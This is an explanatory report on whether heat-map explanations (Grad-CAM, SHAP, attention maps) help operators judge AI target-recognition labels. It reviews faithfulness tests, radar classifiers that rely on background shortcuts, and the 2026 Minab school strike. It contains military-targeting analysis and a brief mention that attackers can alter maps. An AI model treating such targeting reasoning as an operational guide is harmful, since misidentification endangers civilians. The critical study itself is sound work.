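Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining "black boxes" at all. She uses the term for models that are too complicated for anyone to understand, or that their owners keep secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation of such a model cannot match it perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation in place of the model. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

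Matching the model's answers would not be enough either. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict who will be rearrested. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a second model could use race to reproduce most of the first model's predictions. The second model would be a false explanation of the first, because the first never used race.

The Raytheon prototype has this weakness. Stramandinoli and colleagues wanted to explain a sealed target-recognition system, but Grad-CAM could not access its internal values. They therefore trained a second network to stand in for it, using satellite images of aircraft labelled with the number of engines, and made Grad-CAM maps of that network. Many of the maps highlighted wings, tails and engines, as expected. Others highlighted a single wing, or a spot at the edge of the image that barely touched the aircraft. But even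 a sensible map shows how the stand-in counts engines, and the sealed system may count them differently.

Rudin's argument is weaker against Grad-CAM maps of the original network. She defines an explanation as a separate model that imitates the original, which describes LIME and the Raytheon stand-in. Grad-CAM instead uses the network's own gradients, and for the simplest networks its weights are exact. Even then, the map gives only narrow information about the network's output, and it can mislead an operator who reads more into it.

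Her next objection applies even to accurate maps. A saliency map shows which part of the image mattered but not what the network did with it. Rudin shows two essentially identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". She also criticises researchers who publish only the map for the correct label, because readers can't see that the wrong label would have produced a similar one. In targeting, maps for "tank" and "truck" could both cover the vehicle. An operator who saw only the map for "tank" might take the colour on the vehicle as support for that label.

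The other half of the case is about how people respond to explanations. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, cite studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust in the AI, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. They suggest this happens because people treat an explanation that fits their beliefs as confirmation, and often find it easier to explain away any mismatch. Müller also found cases in which maps led people to agree with wrong predictions. An operator who responds this way is more likely to accept both right and wrong labels, as in the invented example of 100 identifications.

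"Maps add nothing" and "maps mislead" are different claims that predict different results. If maps add nothing, operators should make the same errors with or without them. If maps mislead, operators who have them should accept more wrong labels. A map can mislead even operators who never examine it, because its presence can reassure them that the system has reasons for its label.

### Rudin's alternative

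Rudin argues for building an interpretable model from the start, one whose computation people can follow. DARPA had assumed that this usually reduces accuracy. Its call for proposals describes an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and a well-known chart from the programme places deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. Gunning and Aha themselves call it "notional".

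She also gives a reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. A finite dataset often allows many models that are about equally accurate but work in different ways, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple enough to understand. Somebody still has to find such a model for each task.

Her evidence is strongest for data in tables, such as criminal records, where simple models often match complex ones. For images she relies on prototype networks, which select parts of training images as typical of a class, such as the head of a blue jay. The network compares parts of a new image with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to classify it. A target-recognition version could show the operator a patch of the vehicle beside a stored picture of a tank turret. The operator would see both where the patch was and what it had resembled,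 and the comparison would be part of the computation that produced the answer.

According to Rudin, these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, though harder to train. They also learn their own measure of similarity, so two patches could score as similar for reasons a viewer cannot see. Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box, but she lists healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, not military imagery.

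Rudin's position is closer to DARPA's than her paper's title suggests. DARPA funded interpretable models as one of its three strategies, alongside deep networks with built-in explanations and methods such as LIME that approximate a model from outside. Rudin suggests that governments might prohibit black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version of her proposal would require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A military buyer could ask a contractor for the same information without waiting for a law.

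Even so, an interpretable model may not help an operator decide. Fok and Weld report that studies comparing interpretable models with after-the-fact explanations found no significant difference in people's decisions. They argue that researchers on both sides have concentrated on explaining the AI's reasoning, when people need a way to check its answer.

### It depends on what the operator can check

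Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Their standard is "complementary performance", in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

They illustrate the idea with a maze. An AI answers that there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person must trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and confirm the answer if it crosses no walls. This takes much less time than finding a route, and it works however the AI arrived at its answer. A route that crosses a wall doesn't prove the answer wrong, though, because there may be another way through.

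Feature highlights rarely allow this kind of check, according to Fok and Weld, and they give two reasons:

- **Plausible but wrong.** The AI makes a mistake on grounds that look sensible. The map for a truck labelled "tank" covers the vehicle, and nothing in it reveals the error.
- **Right for the wrong reason.** The map covers bare ground, but the vehicle is a tank. An operator who rejects the label makes a mistake, and one who doesn't still has to identify the vehicle from scratch.

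They accept one exception, in which the explanation reveals an obvious flaw. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to worry. A targeting map that lit up only the image border would be a similar warning. Supporters of maps have this case in mind, and the disagreement is largely about how common it is.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier papers. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together beat either alone. In the other 24, they found no such gain they could credit to the explanation. The five successes were a maze task and four question-answering tasks, while the other 24 included both studies that used heat maps on images.

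The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and a checkable explanation is easy to recognise once the results are known. Their standard is also stricter than a military buyer needs. If law or policy requires a human decision, a map could be worth having because operators do better with it than with the label alone, even if the AI would have done better still without them.

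In a variation closer to target identification, the maze has three exits and the AI names the one with the shortest route. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, because the person could compare them, but that drawing only the route to the AI's chosen exit would not help much. By the same logic, a map for "tank" is of little use unless the operator can compare it with a map for "truck". The two maps would also have to differ, and Rudin's maps for "husky" and "flute" show that they may not.

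Müller reaches a similar view by asking what information a task requires. A saliency map gives a location, so it can help if the person doesn't know where to look, or if the location is enough to identify the object. It is of little use if the person has already found the object but cannot tell what it is. Müller bases this partly on older research in which correct highlights consistently helped people inspect images.

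A Maven operator already has a box around the object, which mostly answers the question of where to look. But if the operator has missed a gun barrel sticking out from under camouflage netting, a map that colours the barrel could be very helpful, because the operator can then look there and see it. This would satisfy Fok and Weld as well as Müller. If the vehicle is so blurred that a barrel looks the same as a pole, the map can direct the operator to the right place but cannot show whether it is a barrel or a pole.

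### Where the positions part

Four questions divide the positions, and evidence can bear on each of them.

**Is the map faithful?** The case for maps depends on faithfulness, because a map that misrepresents the classifier cannot reliably reveal that the classifier is bad. Rudin doubts that any explanation of a black box can be trusted to be faithful. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the person can check the answer. If the map's colour falls on a visible gun barrel, the operator has found a barrel, even if the classifier never used it. But with an unfaithful map, the operator could not treat colour in an odd place as a sign that the classifier had gone wrong.

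Saliency maps only partially explain a model, as Kitware acknowledges, and researchers disagree about whether a partial explanation is enough to act on. Rudin thinks the maps omit so much that they may not convey why the model gave its answer. Fok and Weld expect a partial explanation to be enough if it makes checking much easier, as when the AI draws 90% of the route through a maze. But a person checking the maze can see the gap in the route and knows what has to fill it, whereas a Grad-CAM map gives an operator no sign that a cargo bed counted against "tank".

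Turek's slides suggest that explanations in general help people catch more of the AI's errors. Müller's review found that maps tended to help with wrong predictions in AI-focused tasks, but with correct predictions in image-focused tasks. The second pattern is less useful to an operator.

Fok and Weld also question the usual measure of overreliance because it judges a decision by its outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should accept the AI's answer, even on the rare occasion it is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the person went with whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. This is fairer to the operator, but it requires knowing how accurate the AI is in current conditions. It also ignores how much worse one kind of error may be than the other.

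**Do the maps still help when time is short?** Stramandinoli and colleagues want explanations because military decisions are fast, while Turek warns that interpreting them takes effort. On Fok and Weld's account, a map saves time only if checking it is quicker than identifying the vehicle unaided. They compare verification to group decisions, where a member with the right answer can persuade the others if they can recognise it as right and there is enough time to demonstrate it. An operator might need only a second or two to check a map that points to a hidden barrel. If the map only raises a doubt, the operator has to start again with less time left.

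## Whether the map shows what the classifier used

Colour in an odd place can warn an operator of a mistake only if the classifier used that part of the image. This is hard to test because nobody knows in advance what a correct map would look like. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that people cannot draw a correct map by hand, because anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need one.

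A faithful map shows what the classifier used, which may lie outside the object. If a classifier recognises trains by the rails, a faithful map highlights the rails and scores badly on a test of whether the colour falls on the train. The box-drawing test that Selvaraju and colleagues used for Grad-CAM has this limitation because it measures how well a map finds objects. To test faithfulness, researchers change the image, the network's weights or the task, and see whether the map responds as a faithful one should.

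### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The most direct test covers part of the image and records how far the classifier's score falls. With a faithful map, covering a bright area should lower the score more than covering a dim one. Bauer and colleagues measured this on radar images with a correlation:

r = corr(Σ mᵢ, f(x) − f(x′))

The sum adds the map's values mᵢ over the covered pixels, f(x) is the score for the original image, and f(x′) is the score after covering those pixels. The software calculates the sum and the difference in score, f(x) − f(x′), for many sets of pixels and checks whether they rise and fall together.

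Suppose a map gives a tank's gun barrel a value of 6, its tracks 3 and the ground 1. Covering each in turn lowers the classifier's tank score by 5, 2 and 4. The map correctly ranks the barrel highest, but it ranks the tracks above the ground, even though the ground affected the score more. The correlation between the map's values and the drops in score is 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Bauer and colleagues ran the test on 400 images, and the results varied by network and method. Maps from one method, deconvolution, appeared faithful for only two of the six networks. Maps from feature ablation appeared faithful for all six, but the test favours this method, which itself works by covering small patches and recording the change in score. A buyer therefore cannot assume a method that did well on one classifier will do well on another.

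Covering pixels also creates images unlike any the classifier learned from, so the score may fall even if the covered area was unimportant. A black square on a radar image, for example, might resemble a shadow. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reduced this problem by replacing each area with a blurred copy of itself, which keeps the image closer to a natural one.

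### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that leave the image unchanged. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back towards the image. The network gradually loses everything it learned, so a map that depends on this learning should change. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise the wrong labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

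Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly based on it. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative ones to zero as it works back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the classifier's weights were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training. An outline of a tank can look like a convincing explanation even if it contains no information about the classifier.

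In Integrated Gradients maps, a bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. Binder and colleagues cite later work in which the method passes this randomisation test if the comparison keeps the signs. A display that shows only the strength of each value would hide the change in signs from an operator.

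Grad-CAM's pass was also less clear than the summary suggests. On one measure of visual similarity, its maps for a large classifier of photographs changed about as little from the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

Later researchers questioned the randomisation test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observed that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. Even an untrained network may respond to it, so similar maps before and after randomisation could both be right. When they changed the task so that a trained network had to use other parts of the image, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to the network's weights.

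Binder and colleagues showed that passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence that a map is faithful. A map of random noise does extremely well, because two sets of noise never resemble each other. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after. Randomisation and deletion tests can also rank the same methods in opposite orders. In the same study, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on randomisation but clearly better on a deletion test.

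Adebayo and colleagues' basic requirement still holds despite these criticisms, since a map that ignores the network cannot explain it. But passing their test shows only that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the network's weights, which is a much lower standard than showing where the classifier found its evidence.

### Planting a known cue

In the third kind of test, researchers build a task that a network can solve only by using one particular part of the image. They therefore know in advance what the map should highlight, and they check whether it does.

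Yona and Greenfeld tested this with images of digits, some of which had a rectangle or circle beside the digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both to 99% accuracy. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. In the examples they show, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label.

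This is better evidence than a randomisation test because it compares the map with a known answer. However, the experiments did not include Grad-CAM, and the cues were large, separate objects, such as an espresso and a baboon. An operator may need a map that makes a much finer distinction, such as between the turret and the tracks of the same vehicle.

### What averaging the gradients hides

Draelos and Carin trace a flaw in Grad-CAM to the step that averages the gradients. Take a single feature map with these values:

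[3, 1; 0, 0]

Suppose the gradients of the tank score are:

[1, −1; 0, 0]

The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the feature map a weight of zero and shows nothing. Multiplying cell by cell instead gives:

[3, −1; 0, 0]

The top-left cell supports "tank" and the top-right cell counts against it. If the network ends in a single layer that adds up weighted cells, these two cells together raise the score by 3 − 1 = 2. The Grad-CAM map is blank even though the feature map contributed to the label.

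Draelos and Carin call the cell-by-cell method HiResCAM:

Hᶜ = Σₖ (∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

The symbols are the same as in the Grad-CAM formula, and ⊙ means "multiply matching cells". For any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, the cells of H provably add up to the class score, apart from a constant. This is because the layer multiplies each cell by its own weight and adds the results. The gradient for a cell is therefore that weight, and multiplying it by the cell's value gives exactly what the cell contributed to the score.

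The flaw affects only some classifiers. Many networks, including the standard versions of ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet, average each feature map before the final layer. All cells in a feature map then have the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing and the two methods produce the same picture. Draelos and Carin had to use modified versions of ResNet and DenseNet to show a difference. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed to show what the classifier used. A military buyer would therefore need to know which layers the network ends with before relying on either map.

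Even when HiResCAM's guarantee applies, the map is exact only for the cells of the last feature maps. Each cell depends on a large area of the image, so colour over a vehicle may be partly due to the ground beside it.

In the modified networks, the Grad-CAM maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 types of object tested. Crowdworkers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made each one. For 18 of the 20 types, they more often chose the Grad-CAM map as the one focused on the named object. The less faithful map looked more sensible, so an operator cannot judge faithfulness by appearance.

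A map can also suggest that the classifier used the wrong area when it used the right one. In two chest scans where the network predicted lung problems, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. Fok and Weld treat highlighting outside the lung as a good reason for a doctor to worry, but here the Grad-CAM map may have been wrong, in which case the doctor would have worried needlessly.

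### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** As with Integrated Gradients, the values add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would have got on its own.

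Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem is about using such a map to work out how the model would respond to a small change in a feature, for example whether brightening a pixel would raise the tank score.

Three classifiers that each take one pixel as input could all output 0 when the pixel is black and 1 at its actual brightness. Near that brightness, the first classifier's output is still rising, the second's is flat and the third's is falling after an earlier peak. Integrated Gradients, with black as the baseline, gives the pixel a value of 1 in all three cases because its values must add up to the total change in output, a property called completeness. That value correctly measures the change from black, but it doesn't show how the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

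The general result is an inequality:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user may read the map to find out whether the model responds to a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of finding no response when there is none, each calculated for the model on which it is lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both. According to the theorem, no rule for reading the map can guarantee a better combination of the two than guessing.

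The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range of changes the user is asking about, which is usually true of a black image. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough for a model to behave in any chosen way near the image and differently further away. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but purely linear models do not.

The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM has no baseline and its cells do not generally add up to a difference in output, especially after the software removes negative values. In the simplest networks the cells do add up to the score, but the last step of those networks is linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that most methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem is therefore not evidence for or against Grad-CAM. The theorem does apply to SHAP, which produces the maps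 in the defence detector that Al-Omari and colleagues describe.

A guarantee that fails in the worst case may still hold for most real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained networks on three sets of small images and tested whether explanation methods could predict if changing one pixel would raise the output, or affect it much. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and two kinds of gradient map all did about as well as random guessing. Single pixels are a hard test, and an operator is more likely to ask about a whole gun barrel. The result still counts against reading individual pixels on a detailed map as separate pieces of evidence.

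The researchers recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. For ten pixels and a model whose output changes only gradually, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would find an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. Al-Omari's detector processes 35 images a second, and at that speed the runs would take nine and a half minutes. This would suit a developer testing a classifier before use, but not an operator with seconds to decide.

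Maps can also mislead by design, because an attacker can alter a map while the label stays the same.

### Do attention weights explain a transformer?

A map of a transformer's attention weights may not be faithful, even though the weights are part of the model's own computation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify text and found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. Jain and Wallace could also often replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They argued that if two conflicting sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

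Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the replacement weights were artificial, because Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text without requiring any single trained model to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the weights from trained models to a simpler network, which predicted better with the original weights than with the artificial ones, so the original weights contained useful information. They also argued that an explanation can be reasonable without being the only possible one.

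The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an explanation. The critics' standard is more relevant to an operator, because a map that highlights the barrel is a poor guide to the classifier's reasons if a map that highlights the road would fit the same label equally well. But both papers tested networks on text, and those networks were older designs than vision transformers, so neither paper resolves the question for aerial images.

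A patch with a large attention weight can have little influence, because the network multiplies each weight by the content it receives from that patch. For example, if patch A has a weight of 0.7 and content of 0, it contributes nothing, while patch B, with a weight of 0.3 and content of 10, contributes 3. An attention map would still colour patch A more brightly.

Some researchers try to avoid the dispute by designing transformers whose maps are easier to interpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) checks one such network by randomising its weights, and treats the large change in the maps as a sign that they show what the model sees. Binder and colleagues' noise result applies here too. The change shows that the maps depend on the weights, but it doesn't show that the maps highlight the right patches.

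### Vehicle, shadow and background in radar images

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that most research on explanation methods has used ordinary photographs, which differ considerably from images taken from above. For military vehicles, the best evidence comes from radar. Much of it uses MSTAR, a public collection of 1990s radar images of ten vehicle types. Modern networks label about 99% of its standard test images correctly, but not necessarily by recognising the vehicles.

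Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided each image into the vehicle, its shadow and the background, which radar specialists call clutter. They ran the classifier with every combination of the three regions, replacing the missing ones with faint noise. A region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the correct label's score. For the background it is:

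φ(B) = ⅓[v(B) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(B,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(B,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(B,V,S) − v(V,S)]

Here B, V and S are the background, vehicle and shadow, v is the score with only the listed regions present, and ∅ means none of them.

Across eight networks, the background's share ranged from 27% to 50%, the vehicle's from 27% to 53% and the shadow's from 20% to 33%. The network with the 50% background share was still 98% accurate on the test images. Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the contrast in brightness between each vehicle and the ground around it. This contrast varied by vehicle type and was similar in the training and test images, so it helped to identify the type. Evening out the contrast reduced the background's influence, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

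In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested the same weakness without heat maps. He trained separate networks on whole images, on a square around the vehicle, and on images with that square blacked out. He also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle.

| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle area only | Background only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
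| MSTAR | 99.1% | 98.5% | 73.3% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% | 6.9% | 2.5% |

The background-only results show that the ground contains enough information to identify many vehicles. They do not prove that a network given the whole image uses that information, because they came from a different network. The results on new scenes are better evidence that it does. The network trained on whole images did worse there than the one given only the vehicle area, probably because it had learned to rely on backgrounds that were no longer present. Training on more radar data did not solve this problem. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images did even better from the background alone, scoring 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on the familiar ATRNet-STAR scenes.

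Shaya also summarises two earlier MSTAR studies. Belloni and colleagues found that a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the background, and to 27% when they removed the vehicle. Some of the fall after removing the background may have occurred because the altered images were strange. Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on a network that was 97.6% accurate and concluded that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. This agrees with the tests that used no heat map, which suggests that Grad-CAM can reveal a heavy dependence on the background. Finding such a dependence is an AI-focused task that a developer can do before the system reaches an operator.

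Not all classifiers rely on the background. Bauer and colleagues found that most of their maps concentrated on the vehicle, more clearly for the large network VGG16 than for the small MNASNet. They trained the networks on simulated radar images and tested them on real ones, which may have made the background less useful as a shortcut. *IRASNet* (2024) reports that training a network to ignore clutter moved its SHAP values towards the vehicle and shadow.

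Newer explanation methods for radar images aim to produce more complete and detailed maps. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for CNNs on SAR images* (2025) criticises earlier maps for covering important areas incompletely and losing detail on the target. A map that covers more of the vehicle may be easier to read, but it is more faithful only if the classifier used the additional areas.

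The most promising result for an operator comes from Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAHD*. They built a radar classifier with its own heat maps and report that correct labels rested mainly on the vehicle and its shadow, while wrong ones often rested on the background. If this held generally, a heat map that highlighted the background would be a useful warning that the label may be wrong. But they illustrate the pattern with only a few images and don't count how often correct labels also relied on the background. They advise decision-makers not to depend on the classifier's output when it has misclassified something, but an operator does not know when that has happened.

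Colour on the background could be only a weak warning that a label is wrong. Suppose the ten classes in the network that Heiligers and Huizing examined were equally common, and every image from the six clutter-dependent classes produced colour on the background. Then 60 of every 100 maps would look suspicious, but the network made only 2.4 errors per 100 images. An operator who rejected all 60 labels would discard more than 57 correct ones to catch at most two or three errors.

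## What an accurate map still leaves out of a targeting decision

A faithful map shows which parts of the image influenced the classifier's label. An operator deciding whether to accept that label also needs to know what evidence those parts contained and whether it would fit some other object equally well. The operator also needs some information that the image doesn't contain.

### One truck, four readings

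In an invented case, a drone photographs a vehicle beside a barn. The AI labels it "military truck" with a confidence score of 0.91, and the heat map is brightest on the cargo bed. Assume the map is perfectly faithful, so the cargo bed really did add more to the score than any other part of the image. The classifier could still have responded to any of these:

- a weapon mount on the bed
- a tarpaulin over the bed, which armies and farmers both use
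- a shadow across the bed, which will have moved in an hour
- the long, flat shape of the bed, which many farm lorries share

A weapon mount would be a strong reason to accept the label, a tarpaulin or a flat bed a weak one, and a shadow no reason at all. But the map would colour the same place for all four, and on a coarse Grad-CAM grid they may fall in the same cell.

The operator can see whether there is a gun on the bed if the image is sharp, but has to guess between the four readings if it is blurred. Someone who already expects a military truck may well assume that the colour marks a gun.

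Stramandinoli and colleagues see this as a general weakness of methods such as LIME and SHAP, which show the pixels that mattered most. They argue that the people who must judge the AI's output are usually experts in the subject rather than in AI, and prefer explanations built from concepts they already use. For the truck, that would mean the words "gun mount" or "canvas cover" instead of a red patch.

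### Why the other label lost

The map also explains only one label's score, while the operator's question is usually why the vehicle is a military truck and not a farm lorry. Suppose the classifier knows only these two labels, and each part of the vehicle adds a fixed amount to each score:

| Part of the vehicle | Added to "military truck" | Added to "farm lorry" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bed | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
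| Cab | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Wheels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

The network converts the two totals into a probability, which depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−2.3) ≈ 0.91

A faithful map for "military truck" is brightest on the cargo bed, because 5.0 is the largest number in that label's column. But the bed did almost nothing to separate the two labels. Removing its contributions would lower the probability only from 0.91 to 0.89, while removing the cab's would lower it to 0.77. The cab affected the result more than any other part, but it is fairly dim on this map.

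The map for "farm lorry" would also be brightest on the cargo bed, so the two maps could look as alike as Rudin's for "husky" and "flute". Grad-CAM hides negative evidence, but that doesn't affect this example because none of the numbers is negative. Stramandinoli and colleagues list "why" and "why not" as separate questions users might ask an AI, and their own work concentrates on "why".

### What the image does not contain

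A score of 0.91 is the share of probability the classifier assigns to one of the labels it was trained on. If the vehicle is a drilling rig and the training data contained no drilling rigs, the classifier still has to divide the probability between "military truck" and "farm lorry". It may score the rig 0.91 as a military truck, and the map may highlight the long, flat rear. The map does not show that the classifier has never processed such a vehicle. It explains a single output, and Stramandinoli and colleagues point out that such explanations give no insight into how the model would classify other examples. An operator would need a list of the vehicle types, seasons and landscapes in the training data.

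The map also leaves out the age of the image. The same picture produces the same map whether it was taken a minute ago or ten years ago. If the drone photographed the truck 20 minutes before the operator sees the image, and the truck then drove off at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be 13 kilometres away, even though the label and the map are still correct for the picture.

A correct label on a recent picture does not establish that an attack would be lawful. "Military truck" and "soldier" may be accurate labels, but the law of armed conflict protects a military truck used only to carry the wounded and a soldier who is surrendering. Attackers must also weigh the expected harm to nearby civilians. Cropping the image tightly around the vehicle gives a finer map, but it can remove the house next door from the operator's view.

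A lawful strike can still be a bad idea. According to a War on the Rocks essay, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether it should. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks. A picture of his compound would not show those talks.

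### Errors a map can and cannot expose

A map can expose an error only if the operator can see that it differs from the map for a correct label. The difference is visible when the colour falls on the barn or the edge of the picture, or when the box is around a lorry but the colour is on an army truck parked beside it. In each case the operator can notice the mismatch without first identifying the vehicle, although the label may still be right.

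An accurate map usually doesn't help an operator tell when the classifier has confused two similar vehicles. Suppose the map highlights the cargo bed for 95% of correctly labelled military trucks and for 95% of farm lorries mislabelled as military trucks. Seeing the cargo bed highlighted then doesn't change the probability that the label is wrong. People are also most likely to confuse these vehicles, so the map doesn't warn operators of the errors they most need help catching. A good decoy causes the same problem because it is designed to have a truck's features in the same places as a real truck.

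Other errors have no map. If the detector misses a launcher under a net, it produces no label for a map to explain. A mistake in a database record that no classifier produced has no map either.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

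The main published findings come from a September 2026 report by a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission held that US forces had failed to confirm that the building was a military objective and had acted recklessly. The US State Department rejected the report.

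*UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), from the activist site YAC News, lists the mission's sources as interviews, satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and Iranian statements. This evidence is stronger on where the missiles landed than on how US staff chose the building.

US officials have said very little on the record about the cause. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command investigation in March and said it would take as long as necessary, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). President Trump said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In October the Pentagon said the investigation was still ongoing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said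 senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections.

Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from anonymous sources. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the site was still recorded as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

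Commercial satellite images appear to show that new walls and entrances had separated the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst reportedly noticed the changes by 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike seem to conflict. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike*, citing the New York Times, says that the internal US inquiry denied that AI had caused the misidentification. Just Security also reports that officials thought an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted sources who blamed the people who compile target lists. The sources said that the US military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while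 this target would have been fixed and chosen in advance.

By September, however, officials had told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven because they expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These claims can all be true. None of the sources reports that an image classifier labelled the school a military building. The September sources describe people who trusted software to catch a mistake already in the records. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly suggests that AI turned faulty intelligence into decisions faster, with fewer chances to verify it, but did not necessarily create that intelligence.

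If these accounts are right, Grad-CAM could not have produced a heat map, because it starts from a class score and a database entry has none. Using a classifier might not have improved the result. In a satellite image from 2013, the school building was still part of the military compound, so "military compound" would have been a reasonable label and a faithful map would have coloured the buildings. With a recent image, a map might have drawn the operator's eye to the football pitch, but anyone who opened the image could have seen the pitch without the map.

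Software that compares old and new images would have been more relevant. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for such a comparison, and that it is unclear whether anyone did. A heat map for that software could have marked the new wall, but the analyst had reportedly found the changes years earlier, and the information never reached the people choosing targets.

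Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times. This addresses the reported cause more directly than explaining a classifier would.

### When a partial explanation is worth having

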